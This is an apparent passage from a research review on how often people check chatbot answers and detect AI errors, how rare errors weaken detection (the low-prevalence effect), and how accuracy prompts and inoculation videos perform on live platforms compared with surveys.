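In a larger study, *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people recruited through Prolific to answer six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more, press a button that opened a Google search, or go anywhere else on the web. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened, because the researchers thought people might tire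 of reporting their own searches or decide not to admit to them.

Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one page that was not an AI tool for each of the six questions, 63 did so for none, and 54 (27%) did so for some. Participants therefore looked outside AI tools for between 46% and 64% of all the answers, depending on how many those 54 checked. An average in that range describes very few participants, because most checked either every answer or none.

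This result differs sharply from the survey by Warren and colleagues, in which 95% put themselves in the middle. Both results could be right. The six questions were all factual puzzles answered in a single sitting. A person who always checks medical answers and never checks recipes would honestly report checking "some of the time", but would probably treat six similar questions alike. People may also say "sometimes" because few like to call themselves careless or obsessive.

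The decision to check depended mostly on the person. In the study's statistical model of who opened non-AI pages, differences between people accounted for about 90% of the variation that the measured factors didn't explain, and differences between questions accounted for almost none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check, and people were more likely to check when they thought a question would be hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was actually wrong had no detectable effect on checking.

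The result for trust gives some support to surveys, since people's answers on a short questionnaire were related to what they did. But Yazan and colleagues asked about trust after the task, so some participants may have reported low trust because they had just caught the chatbot in a mistake. Participants in *Verification Without Distrust* instead described checking as a routine that had little to do with trust. One usually trusted the chatbot's answers but added that they "always check the response".

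People's accounts of how they check also differ from what the extension recorded. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, reading the chatbot's own sources was one of the three most common methods. In the experiment, only about 1% of the non-AI pages participants opened were pages the chatbot had linked to. If people who check generally start a new search, Pew's figure for clicks on links in summaries leaves out most checking. But the experiment placed a Google search button right beside the chatbot, which made a new search unusually easy and may have prompted people who would not otherwise have checked.

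Participants who checked more, by opening more non-AI pages, were no more accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong. This is partly because the researchers chose questions that confuse search engines as well as chatbots, and took the wrong answer options from misleading search results. A search would probably help more with an ordinary question. Still, people who truthfully say they always check AI answers may not be protecting themselves from errors.

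### Doubt and checking in chat records

Chat records show what people do when no researcher has set them a question. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied two large collections of English chatbot conversations. ShareChat consists of conversations that users made public, which may be more unusual than those they kept private. WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to let researchers collect them.

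Biswas and Lin paired each chatbot answer with the user's next message and had a language model sort the messages. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that, according to an official notice, applications close on Friday. A user who asks "Where does it say that?" is checking, one who replies "The notice says Monday" is challenging, and one who goes on to ask how to fill in the form is accepting. The researchers left out answers that contained nothing to check and replies unrelated to the answer. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 exchanges.

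That is far above Pew's 1%, but it measures a different act. A user who types "Are you sure?" is asking the same system again, which shows skepticism but doesn't verify the answer. A user who challenges an answer may have just read the notice, which would be real verification, or may only be remembering what someone told them. This kind of checking also takes only a few words, while opening and reading a source can take minutes.

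The 28.7% also excludes answers that ended a conversation, because the researchers needed a reply to classify. It therefore misses people who get an answer, believe it and close the window. If each of the 98,007 conversations ended with one more answer that the user could have questioned but didn't, the rate would drop to about 23%. Some of the people who left may have checked the answer elsewhere, which the chat would not show.

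The model's sorting of messages adds some uncertainty. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels. Nobody measured how many messages of either kind it missed, so the true rate could be higher.

Doubt was also concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, Biswas and Lin picked out the 10% with the most checking and challenging, in which users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations made up 14% of those that began with a request for technical help, 12% of those seeking information and 5% of those about writing. Users probably notice technical errors more often because a program that fails to run produces an error message, while a false date in an essay doesn't.

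The wording of an answer was little help in predicting how the user would respond. Biswas and Lin's predictions from features of the answer, such as hedging or a mention of experts, scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from the topic, the kind of request and how far the conversation had gone scored slightly higher, at 0.59. This fits Yazan and colleagues' finding that checking depends more on the person than on the answer. However, differences between conversations may not reflect differences between people, since the same user may accept everything in one chat and dispute everything in the next.

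The answers also often had no links to follow. By the researchers' automatic count, about 32% of them appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The collections may have lost some links that users could see at the time. Without a link, the easiest check was to ask the chatbot for its source.

Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, studied 9,830 of its users' conversations for its AI Fluency Index. The conversations came from one week in January 2026, and all had several exchanges. Anthropic used Claude to look for 11 kinds of user behaviour in each conversation, including checking facts, asking Claude to explain its reasoning and pointing out missing context.

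In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced a finished piece of work such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

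Anthropic suggests that people may assume work is finished because it looks finished. This would fit the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which an explanation made wrong answers look far better justified. Anthropic also gives two less worrying explanations. Facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout, and users may test the work outside the chat by running the program or showing the document to a colleague. The second explanation is hard to dismiss for code, which people nearly always run, but less convincing for a report, which a colleague may skim and approve because it looks finished to them too.

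Conversations in which users refined Claude's work over several messages were 5.6 times as likely to include a question about its reasoning as those in which they accepted the first answer. Anthropic recommends refining, but does not claim that it causes people to question more. Conversation length could explain part of the difference, because Anthropic recorded only whether a behaviour occurred at least once, and someone who sends ten messages has more chances to ask a question than someone who sends two.

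### Students who received wrong answers

Neither set of chat records indicates whether the answers were right, so a user who accepted an answer without comment may have been careless or right to accept it. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) could distinguish these cases in *Do Students Rely on AI?* because they studied quizzes with known answers.

In autumn 2023 the researchers replaced the human partners in a university study programme with ChatGPT (GPT-4) for half an hour of some sessions. The students were taking courses in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics or public health, and 182 of them consulted the chatbot about at least one quiz problem, producing 315 conversations. The researchers used GPT-4o, a later model, to judge whether the chatbot's answers were correct and relevant to the student's question, and whether the student followed them. Its judgements matched those of human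 experts more than 85% of the time on a small test set. Teaching assistants marked the students' final answers.

| Chatbot's answers | Conversations | Student followed them | Right final answer among those who followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 65 (50%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 17 (57%) |

In the other 47 conversations, the chatbot's answers were correct but irrelevant, often because the student had not told it what the problem was.

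Students followed wrong answers almost as often as correct and relevant ones. The gap was 8 percentage points, which could easily be chance with only 56 wrong answers, so there is no good evidence that students could tell them apart.

When the chatbot gave good advice, students ignored it and then failed 22% of the time, about the same as the 23% of the time they followed wrong advice and then failed. Zheng and colleagues draw a more reassuring conclusion from the raw counts, which were 46 conversations for ignoring good advice and 13 for following wrong advice. They take the gap as a sign that students did not rely on the AI too much, but it arose because the chatbot gave good advice nearly four times as often as wrong advice.

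The last column of the table is a reason for caution about all these figures. Students who followed wrong answers ended up right slightly more often than those who followed correct ones, which would be strange if "wrong" meant that the chatbot had given them the wrong solution. This may be because GPT-4o marked a whole conversation as wrong if the chatbot contradicted itself anywhere in it. A student could then follow the correct part of the advice, perhaps after noticing the contradiction. Some of the 30 students counted as following a wrong answer may therefore have checked it successfully.

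The setting was also unusual because few of the students knew ChatGPT well in 2023, and many had no particular wish to use it. Nearly half consulted it on only one problem. Students who now use a chatbot every day may have learned which answers to doubt, or they may have stopped questioning its answers.

### What the records leave out

Each set of records leaves out part of what a researcher would need to know.

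| Records | Checks made elsewhere | Doubt people kept to themselves | Whether the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: web addresses | Partly, if on a tracked device | No | No |
| Yazan and colleagues: web addresses during a task | Yes, in the same browser | Partly, from questions after each answer | Yes |
| Biswas and Lin: public and donated chats | Only if the user mentions them | No | No |
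| Anthropic: Claude chats | Only if the user mentions them | No | No |
| Zheng and colleagues: quiz chats | Only if the student mentions them | No | Yes, in a model's judgement |

Chat records make people look less careful than they are, because they miss private doubts and checks made elsewhere. If a nurse doubts a chatbot's answer about a dose and asks a pharmacist, the chat looks the same as if she had believed it. A user may also recognise an error from their own knowledge and ignore it. Chat records therefore can't prove that people who say they check are exaggerating. Pew's browsing records are better evidence of exaggeration, but only about links in search summaries.

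Not knowing which answers were wrong is a more serious problem, because the rate of checking means little without that information. Suppose someone gets 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and checks 30. If they choose at random, they will check about three of the ten errors. If they have a good sense of when to be suspicious, they might check nine. In both cases the recorded rate would be 30%, and the person would answer "sometimes" in a survey.

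The limited evidence suggests that people's checking is closer to random than targeted at wrong answers. Participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, and the students followed both at similar rates. But researchers or teachers set the questions in each study. People who ask about their own street or job may find it much easier to suspect a wrong answer.

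## Whether detection changes when errors are rare or costly

Participants in the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues saw twelve wrong answers and six right ones. People who use a chatbot at home meet a smaller share of errors, and sometimes have much more to lose by missing one. When errors are rarer, a larger share of the answers people doubt turn out to be right, even if they judge each answer exactly as they would in the lab. Rarity may also change how people judge the answers.

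### What a doubt is worth

If rating an answer as inaccurate counts as flagging it, participants in the 2024 experiment flagged 41% of the errors on average and roughly 10% of the true answers. The table applies these rates to 6,000 answers, first with the lab's share of errors and then assuming 5% are errors.

| | Two thirds wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 4,000 | 300 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 1,640 | 123 |
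| Right answers flagged | 200 | 570 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 89% | 18% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 57% | 3% |

The fourth row comes from

share of flags that are correct = (w × d) ÷ (w × d + (1 − w) × f)

where w is the share of answers that are wrong, d the chance of flagging a wrong answer and f the chance of flagging a right one.

The person spots errors equally well in both columns. But in the lab nearly all their doubts are justified, while with the more accurate chatbot about four in five are false alarms. Someone who checked every answer they doubted from that chatbot would usually find it was right, and might reasonably stop checking.

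How often real assistants are wrong depends on what people ask and what counts as an error. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, counting missing or misleading sources, and a major accuracy problem in 20%. The second figure is closer to what the lab studies mean by an error. At a 20% error rate, about half of the person's flags would be correct. The rate is probably lower for everyday questions today, because news is a hard subject for chatbots, as the facts keep changing, and companies have since replaced the 2025 models.

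### Sensitivity and threshold

The arithmetic so far assumes that people flag 41% of errors however rare the errors are. But according to signal detection theory, that rate could change even if people's ability to recognise errors stayed the same. Psychologists first developed the theory to study the senses, and researchers now apply it to false news too, as *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* explains.

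Imagine that every answer arouses some amount of suspicion. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors sound sensible and some truths sound odd. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups are. The threshold is how much suspicion a person needs before calling an answer wrong. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, then

sensitivity = z(chance of flagging a wrong answer) − z(chance of flagging a right answer)

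where z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For 41% and 10%, this gives −0.23 − (−1.28) = 1.05, so the average wrong answer is about one standard deviation more suspicious than the average right one. The next table keeps sensitivity at that value and moves only the threshold.

| Threshold | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Answers misjudged when two thirds are wrong | Answers misjudged when 5% are wrong |
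|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (suspicious) | 30% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| As in the 2024 experiment | 10% | 41% | 43% | 12% |
| High (trusting) | 2% | 16% | 57% | 6% |

A person who wants to misjudge as few answers as possible should be more trusting in daily use, where errors are rarer, than in the lab. If people adjust this way, someone who catches 41% of errors in an experiment might catch only 16% in daily use, even though they are just as able to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

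### When targets are rare

Psychologists have tested this kind of adjustment for two decades in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first such experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. Participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared on 50% of the screens, and 30% when targets appeared on 1%. This increase in misses is called the low-prevalence effect.

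*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one. This threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, though smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the figure. People's ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not change reliably. Drifting attention may also contribute to missed targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most such misses to it. Under either explanation, people who see mostly accurate AI answers would be more likely to miss the occasional error.

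The effect also occurs outside the laboratory, among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the regular caseload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Half showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that cancers made up only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

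This study compared lab and real detection directly, using the same items and some of the same people, and the detection rate was higher in the lab than in real work. Besides the difference in rarity, the radiologists knew that the lab session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since the radiologists should have tried harder when they thought the patients were real. Interruptions and workload might explain part of it. Someone who wants to apply the result to chatbots needs to separate these causes, though that isn't necessary for judging whether a lab detection rate will hold in the clinic.

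Feedback matters even more for chatbots. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the threshold moved further when participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. People who get constant feedback learn that targets are rare. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback, so the visual-search results may overstate how far their threshold would move. The effect can even reverse when people sort items into categories one at a time without feedback. As one category becomes rarer, they sometimes start to include borderline items in it that they would previously have left out. Rating chatbot answers one by one resembles sorting more than searching, so a user whose assistant rarely makes serious mistakes might begin to treat small slips as errors.

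But even without feedback, people can become less ready to report a target if they know it is rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. The students received no feedback during the main task, but the researchers told them what share of the cells were cancerous. When that share was 10%, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. Taking a majority vote among seven students made misses slightly more common, because voting makes an error more frequent when most people already make it.

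The same paper includes a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. Users also saw practice images, mixed in with the others, for which they learned the right answer. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the practice images from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. Their threshold for labeling a cell cancerous evidently depended on how common they believed such cells were, which can differ from the actual rate.

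### Rare errors in news and AI answers

Research on false headlines has found a similar adjustment. Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, randomly gave participants a news feed of mostly true or mostly false headlines. Participants made more mistakes, and faster ones, on whichever kind was less common. After many true headlines, they were more likely to accept a false one, and their expectations carried over when the feed changed. Orchinik considers this habit sensible when most news is true.

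*The news we use* (Webster, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Altay and colleagues that varied the share of false headlines from 17% to 83%. The share did not affect how well participants told true headlines from false ones, but a higher share made them more overconfident in their ability to do so. The two results are compatible if the share of false items changes people's threshold but not their sensitivity.

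Few studies show people a realistic share of fake news. Of the 881 studies that Webster and colleagues reviewed, 36% showed equal numbers of real and fake stories and only 8% showed more real ones. Taking part in a study may also make people suspicious by alerting them to fake news. *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news* suggests this may be why participants in two experiments it cites marked only 45% and 40% of headlines as real when half of them were.

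Both findings suggest that lab studies of AI errors overstate how many errors people notice in ordinary use. The 2024 experiment gave no feedback, but some major errors were so blatant that participants could have guessed that errors were common. With only 18 answers, they had little time to adjust the expectations they brought from their own use of chatbots. The overstatement could therefore be much smaller than the fall from 41% to 16% in the example.

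Researchers could measure how the rarity of errors affects detection by repeating the experiment with one wrong answer in 18 for some participants and 12 in 18 for others, then comparing how often each group flagged the same errors. The main obstacle is cost. Each participant in the first group would judge only one error instead of 12, so that group would have to be far larger.

How rare errors are probably also affects how much people check. *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, by Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, found that children aged four to seven gathered more evidence about a new claim when more of the statements they had just heard were false. Adults using an accurate chatbot may likewise check less than study participants who have just noticed it make several mistakes. This is a guess based on a study of 122 young children, but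 it agrees with the research on headlines.

### How people respond to the errors they see

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) varied the error rate of an AI tool and measured whether people would pay to use it. The 577 American participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, such as a row of boxes joined by arrows. Each time, they saw a sketch of the intended diagram and the prompt someone had written, then guessed whether the tool would succeed before seeing the result. They earned 10 cents for each correct guess. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for half the participants and on the most complex for the other half.

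Participants then had a series of new diagrams to make. For each one, they could bid for the chance to use the tool, and they earned 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The computer drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the random price instead of their bid and wrote a prompt. Under these rules nobody gains by bidding more or less than they think the chance is worth, so the bids measure reliance with small amounts of real money at stake. Participants did not see the results of their prompts until the end, so they could not learn from them during the task.

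| Failures seen | Average bid | Success rate the bid implies | Success rate seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.27 | 54% | 90% |
| 3 in 10 | $0.24 | 48% | 70% |
| 5 in 10 | $0.21 | 42% | 50% |

Seeing more errors reduced use, as Anthis and colleagues had predicted, but bids changed much less than the tool's success rate. The third column divides each bid by the 50-cent reward, which gives the chance of success at which someone indifferent to risk would break even. Between the best and worst versions of the tool, the success rate participants had seen fell by 40 percentage points, while the rate implied by their bids fell by only 12. Some caution was reasonable, because participants had to write their own prompts and might have expected to do it badly. Still, the pattern matches earlier research on automated aids. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on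 more reliable aids, but by less than the added reliability warrants.

Anthis and colleagues found no clear support for their second prediction, that errors on easy tasks would put people off more because such errors are surprising and make a tool seem unpredictable. Average bids were $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference did not grow when participants saw several errors. The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so a smaller one may exist.

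There were two exceptions. Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. Survey answers about how useful AI is also fell slightly more after errors on easy tasks, even though bids overall didn't. Ratings showed a similar pattern in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), where participants rated an AI that looked for people near the track. They gave it about 95 when it found everyone, about 70 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 56 when it missed people who were easy to see. Ratings may therefore exaggerate how much an embarrassing mistake, such as miscounting the letters in a word, puts people off using a chatbot.

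The diagram experiment didn't test whether people notice errors, because the sketch made every failure obvious. Cutting the failures from five in ten to one in ten raised the average bid by only 6 cents. This suggests that a lab study whose participants catch an AI making many mistakes will understate how much people rely on a more accurate one, but perhaps not by much.

### Higher stakes

When errors are rare, people misjudge the fewest answers if they use a trusting threshold, but that count treats a missed error and a needless doubt as equally bad, which they often aren't. If 5% of answers are wrong, moving from the trusting threshold to the one in the 2024 experiment catches about 13 more errors per 1,000 answers and adds about 76 needless doubts. That is worth doing only if missing an error is more than six times as bad as a needless doubt, as it easily is for a wrong dose of medicine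 but not for a wrong film release date.

Whether people check an AI's answer seems to depend on the possible consequences of an error. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reaches this conclusion, but notes that most studies set people tasks in controlled settings. Experiments can vary payment more easily than these consequences, and the evidence that Raees and Papangelis cited suggests that higher payment makes people more careful.

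But money doesn't fully cancel the effect of rarity. In the visual-search experiments of *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a target's frequency mattered more than its reward, although participants found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards were unequal. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, a later paper on the headline experiment, reports the same pattern when the experiment was repeated with incentives. The radiologists missed nearly a third of the added cancers when they believed patients' lives were at stake.

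Lab studies with flat payments probably understate how carefully people treat an answer about a drug or a mortgage. For trivial questions, they may overstate it, because researchers can exclude participants who skim, but people who skim still use AI at home. Nahar and colleagues, for example, paid people $3.60 whether or not they judged well, but excluded 25 who finished in under eight minutes and three who failed attention checks.

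### Months of use

Long practice doesn't protect people from the low-prevalence effect. The radiologists had 5 to 30 years of experience, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Months of using a chatbot might still make people better at catching its errors, because they could learn which kinds of answer to doubt. That would raise their sensitivity as well as move their threshold.

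The evidence is thin, since most experiments on reliance last a single session. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), some ChatGPT users said they expected high accuracy at first but grew cautious after noticing errors. Most thought they could generally tell when an answer was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. These accounts are from memory and include only the errors people noticed, so they can't show how many errors people missed.

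Because users miss some errors, it is hard to predict whether experience will make them more or less trusting. Take a user who flags errors at the rates in the 2024 experiment and whose chatbot is wrong 5% of the time. If she looks up every answer she doubts, and always finds the truth, she will confirm errors in about 2% of all answers and may conclude that the chatbot is better than it is. If she looks nothing up and trusts her doubts, she will think that about 12% of its answers are wrong. Over time she would become more trusting in the first case and more suspicious in the second, even though the chatbot and her initial ability to spot its mistakes are the same in both.

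## Whether warnings and prompts that work in surveys work on live platforms

Companies can put a warning beside an AI answer, or remind people to think about accuracy before sharing something. A survey can quickly estimate the effect of a warning or reminder by showing it to half the participants. A test on a live platform needs far more people and often the platform's help. Researchers have tested only a few kinds of warnings and prompts on live platforms, mostly to reduce the spread of false news rather than AI errors.

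### Accuracy prompts in surveys

An accuracy prompt is a short reminder to consider whether something is true. It doesn't tell people which posts are false, so a platform can show it without fact-checking them. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why such a short reminder might change what people share. They showed 1,015 Americans 36 political headlines, half of them false. One group judged whether each headline was accurate, and the other said whether they would consider sharing it.

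Participants rated true headlines as accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones, but were willing to share them only 5.9 points more often. Whether a headline suited the participant's own party affected sharing more than accuracy ratings (19.3 points compared with 10.1). One false headline was about the arrest of 500 migrants with suicide vests. Among Republicans, 15.7% of those asked about its accuracy thought it was accurate, but 51.1% of those asked about sharing said they would consider sharing it.

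People might share false headlines because they believe them, because they care more about their party than about truth, or because they aren't thinking about truth at the time. In another experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked some participants to rate each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it. They estimated that inattention explained 51% of the willingness to share false headlines, mistaken belief 33%, and a preference for sharing things known to be false 16%. Inattention may matter less than this estimate suggests, because Bell and Buchner found that some of the apparent carelessness comes from how researchers word the sharing question.

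If inattention is a large part of the problem, a reminder to consider accuracy should help. Pennycook and colleagues asked some participants to rate the accuracy of a single non-political headline before the sharing task. These participants were less willing than others to share false headlines, and about equally willing to share true ones. Their discernment, the gap between their willingness to share true and false headlines, was 2.0 times as large as that of other participants in one experiment and 2.4 times as large in another.

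Those ratios make the effects sound larger than they are, because discernment was small to begin with. Suppose people would share 40% of true headlines and 35% of false ones, and a prompt cuts false sharing by a tenth, to 31.5%. Discernment, the gap between the two rates, rises from 5 points to 8.5, an increase of 70%. The 10% fall in false sharing describes the same result and is easier to compare with a count of false posts on a platform.

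On that scale, prompts in surveys typically reduce the sharing of false claims by 9% to 10%, according to Lin and Pennycook's *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024). They cite a study of more than 34,000 people in 16 countries, in which a prompt reduced sharing by 9.4%.

The effect was smaller in a trial that resembled a live one but measured only sharing intentions. Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2022), in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, recruited Facebook users through advertisements and questioned them in Facebook Messenger with an automated chatbot. In the main stage, with 10,531 people, those who saw no prompt wanted to share 46.6% of the false posts about COVID-19. An accuracy prompt lowered this by 2.3 percentage points, a relative reduction of 4.9%, and did not significantly change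 the figure for true posts. The 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction runs from under 1% to about 9%, so the real effect could be close to the usual survey result or almost nothing.

Prompts also depend on people recognising a falsehood once they think about it. In three of Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, the prompt reduced sharing most for the headlines that seemed least accurate, with correlations of .61 to .71 between a headline's perceived accuracy and the effect. Lin and Pennycook saw this as a reason prompts might fail on live platforms. If false posts there are more plausible than the blatant falsehoods in most surveys, or if the people who share them believe them, a reminder to think about accuracy should have little effect.

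### Prompts on Twitter and Facebook

In the first live test, which was small, Pennycook and colleagues privately messaged 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rated as very untrustworthy. They asked each user how accurate one non-political headline was. They randomized the day each user got the message, so they could compare users who had just received it with users who had not yet received it.

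Over the next 24 hours, the average trustworthiness of the news sites users shared rose by 0.007 from 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, an increase of about 2%. The increase was 4.8% when the researchers left out days on which a user would have tweeted nothing either way. They also report that discernment became 2.8 times as large, but it also started low, since nearly half the news sites these users shared published false or misleading content.

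The result held in most of the 192 ways the researchers analysed the data. It came entirely from retweets without comment, which take little thought, and not from posts in which users wrote something. That supports the inattention account. But the researchers could not tell whether users had read the message, and could send it only to people who had followed their accounts back.

Lin and Pennycook report two much larger trials, which used advertisements. In early 2023, Meta's researchers ran one on 33 million American Facebook users. Over three weeks, people in the treatment group saw an average of 3.2 advertisements containing accuracy prompts, such as tips for thinking critically or a nine-second video encouraging people to "check for accuracy". The control group saw ordinary advertisements instead. The researchers counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's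 classifier had flagged it.

In the hour after the first prompt, users who had shared misinformation in the previous week were 2.6% less likely to share any than similar users in the control group (confidence interval about 0.8% to 4.4%). Only 6.5% of the sample had shared misinformation that week, and the prompt had no detectable effect on everyone else. It also did not significantly change how many other posts people shared.

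Over the full three weeks, the prompts had no detectable effect even on recent sharers. This is consistent with the first result. Suppose someone spends 40 hours on Facebook in three weeks and sees three prompts, each of which reduces the misinformation they share by 2.6% for an hour. The reduction over all 40 hours would be about 0.2%, which could easily be too small to detect. This problem rarely shows up in surveys, because participants make all their sharing decisions within minutes of seeing the prompt.

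In the Twitter trial, academic researchers showed users more prompts, about three a day for at least eight days. The prompts were drawn from 50 different videos so that people would not learn to ignore them. The 75,763 users, split across three experiments, had recently shared links to low-quality news sites, tweets about a "deep state", or hashtags linked to an anti-vaccination protest in Canada. Those assigned to see the prompts retweeted 3.7% less low-quality material than the control group, and the effect did not fade during the campaign.

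Only about 60% of the users assigned to the prompts saw one, so the effect on those who did must have been larger than the 3.7% effect across all assigned users. Lin and Pennycook estimate it at 6.3%, close to 3.7% divided by 0.6.

The total of 75,763 leaves out a fourth experiment, with 81,290 users who had not recently shared links to low-quality sites. The prompts had no detectable effect on them. When Lin and Pennycook combined all four experiments, the average reduction was under 1% and no longer statistically significant. This is no reason to dismiss the other three experiments, since people who share nothing false can't share less of it. But the 3.7% and 6.3% figures apply to frequent sharers of low-quality material, not to ordinary users.

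| Test of accuracy prompts | What researchers measured | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Typical survey experiments | Stated willingness to share false claims | 9% to 10% |
| Messenger survey, Kenya and Nigeria | Stated willingness to share false posts | 4.9% |
| Facebook, first hour, recent sharers | Chance of sharing any misinformation | 2.6% |
| Facebook, three weeks, recent sharers | Chance of sharing any misinformation | None detected |
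| Twitter, all active sharers assigned to prompts | Amount of low-quality material shared | 3.7% |
| Twitter, active sharers who saw a prompt | Amount of low-quality material shared | 6.3% |

These figures are all relative reductions, but in different things, so they can only be compared roughly. The comparison suggests that surveys overstate the effect of a prompt by a factor of about 1.5 to 4, at least while the prompt is fresh.

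Some of the shrinkage comes from differences in measurement and exposure, not in how people respond to prompts. A survey researcher knows which headlines are false, whereas the Twitter researchers had to judge most retweets by the site they linked to, and untrustworthy sites also publish true stories. If half the posts counted as misinformation were true, and a prompt reduced sharing of only the false ones by 5%, the recorded reduction would be 2.5%. Many Facebook users also probably scrolled past the prompt, which survey participants can't do.

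The difference between the effects in surveys and on platforms is far larger in absolute terms. If one in 100 recent sharers on a platform would share misinformation in a given hour, a 2.6% relative reduction would stop 26 people in every 100,000. If 40% of people in a survey would share a false headline, a 10% relative reduction would stop 4,000 in every 100,000.

A prompt could also reduce sharing more on a live platform than in a survey, because each share it prevents might have led to others. If a headline's chain of retweets normally comes to about ten shares, and everyone in the chain had just seen a prompt, cutting the rate at which people pass it on by 2.6% would shorten the chain to about eight. Neither a survey nor a trial that compares individual users would record most of that reduction. The reduction would be small for chatbot answers, which seldom start such chains.

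### Inoculation videos

Some researchers try to teach people to recognise manipulation instead of reminding them to think about accuracy. They call this inoculation, by analogy with vaccines, because it exposes people to a weak example of a misleading technique and explains how it works. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one technique. They tested all five in online experiments, then ran two as YouTube ads.

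| | Emotional language | False dichotomies |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the technique, online experiment | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Discernment in sharing intentions, online experiment | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Recognising the technique, YouTube | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The numbers are effect sizes, roughly in standard deviations (Cohen's d for the experiments and Cohen's h for YouTube). The effect on recognition was about a tenth as large on YouTube as in the experiments for one video and a fifth as large for the other. The YouTube effect averaged 0.09 across the two videos, slightly below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. An effect of that size means at most 4 or 5 percentage points more right answers.

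Part of that gap comes from differences in measurement. Participants in the online experiments rated ten posts straight after watching, and averaging their ratings inflated the standardised effect. YouTube viewers answered one multiple-choice question within 24 hours of watching. The ten-to-one and five-to-one ratios therefore exaggerate how much less people learned on YouTube.

The YouTube study also couldn't show whether people behaved differently, because YouTube doesn't publish data on viewing behaviour. In the online experiments, the videos improved sharing intentions much less than they improved recognition. If the same happened on YouTube, the effect on sharing would be very small.

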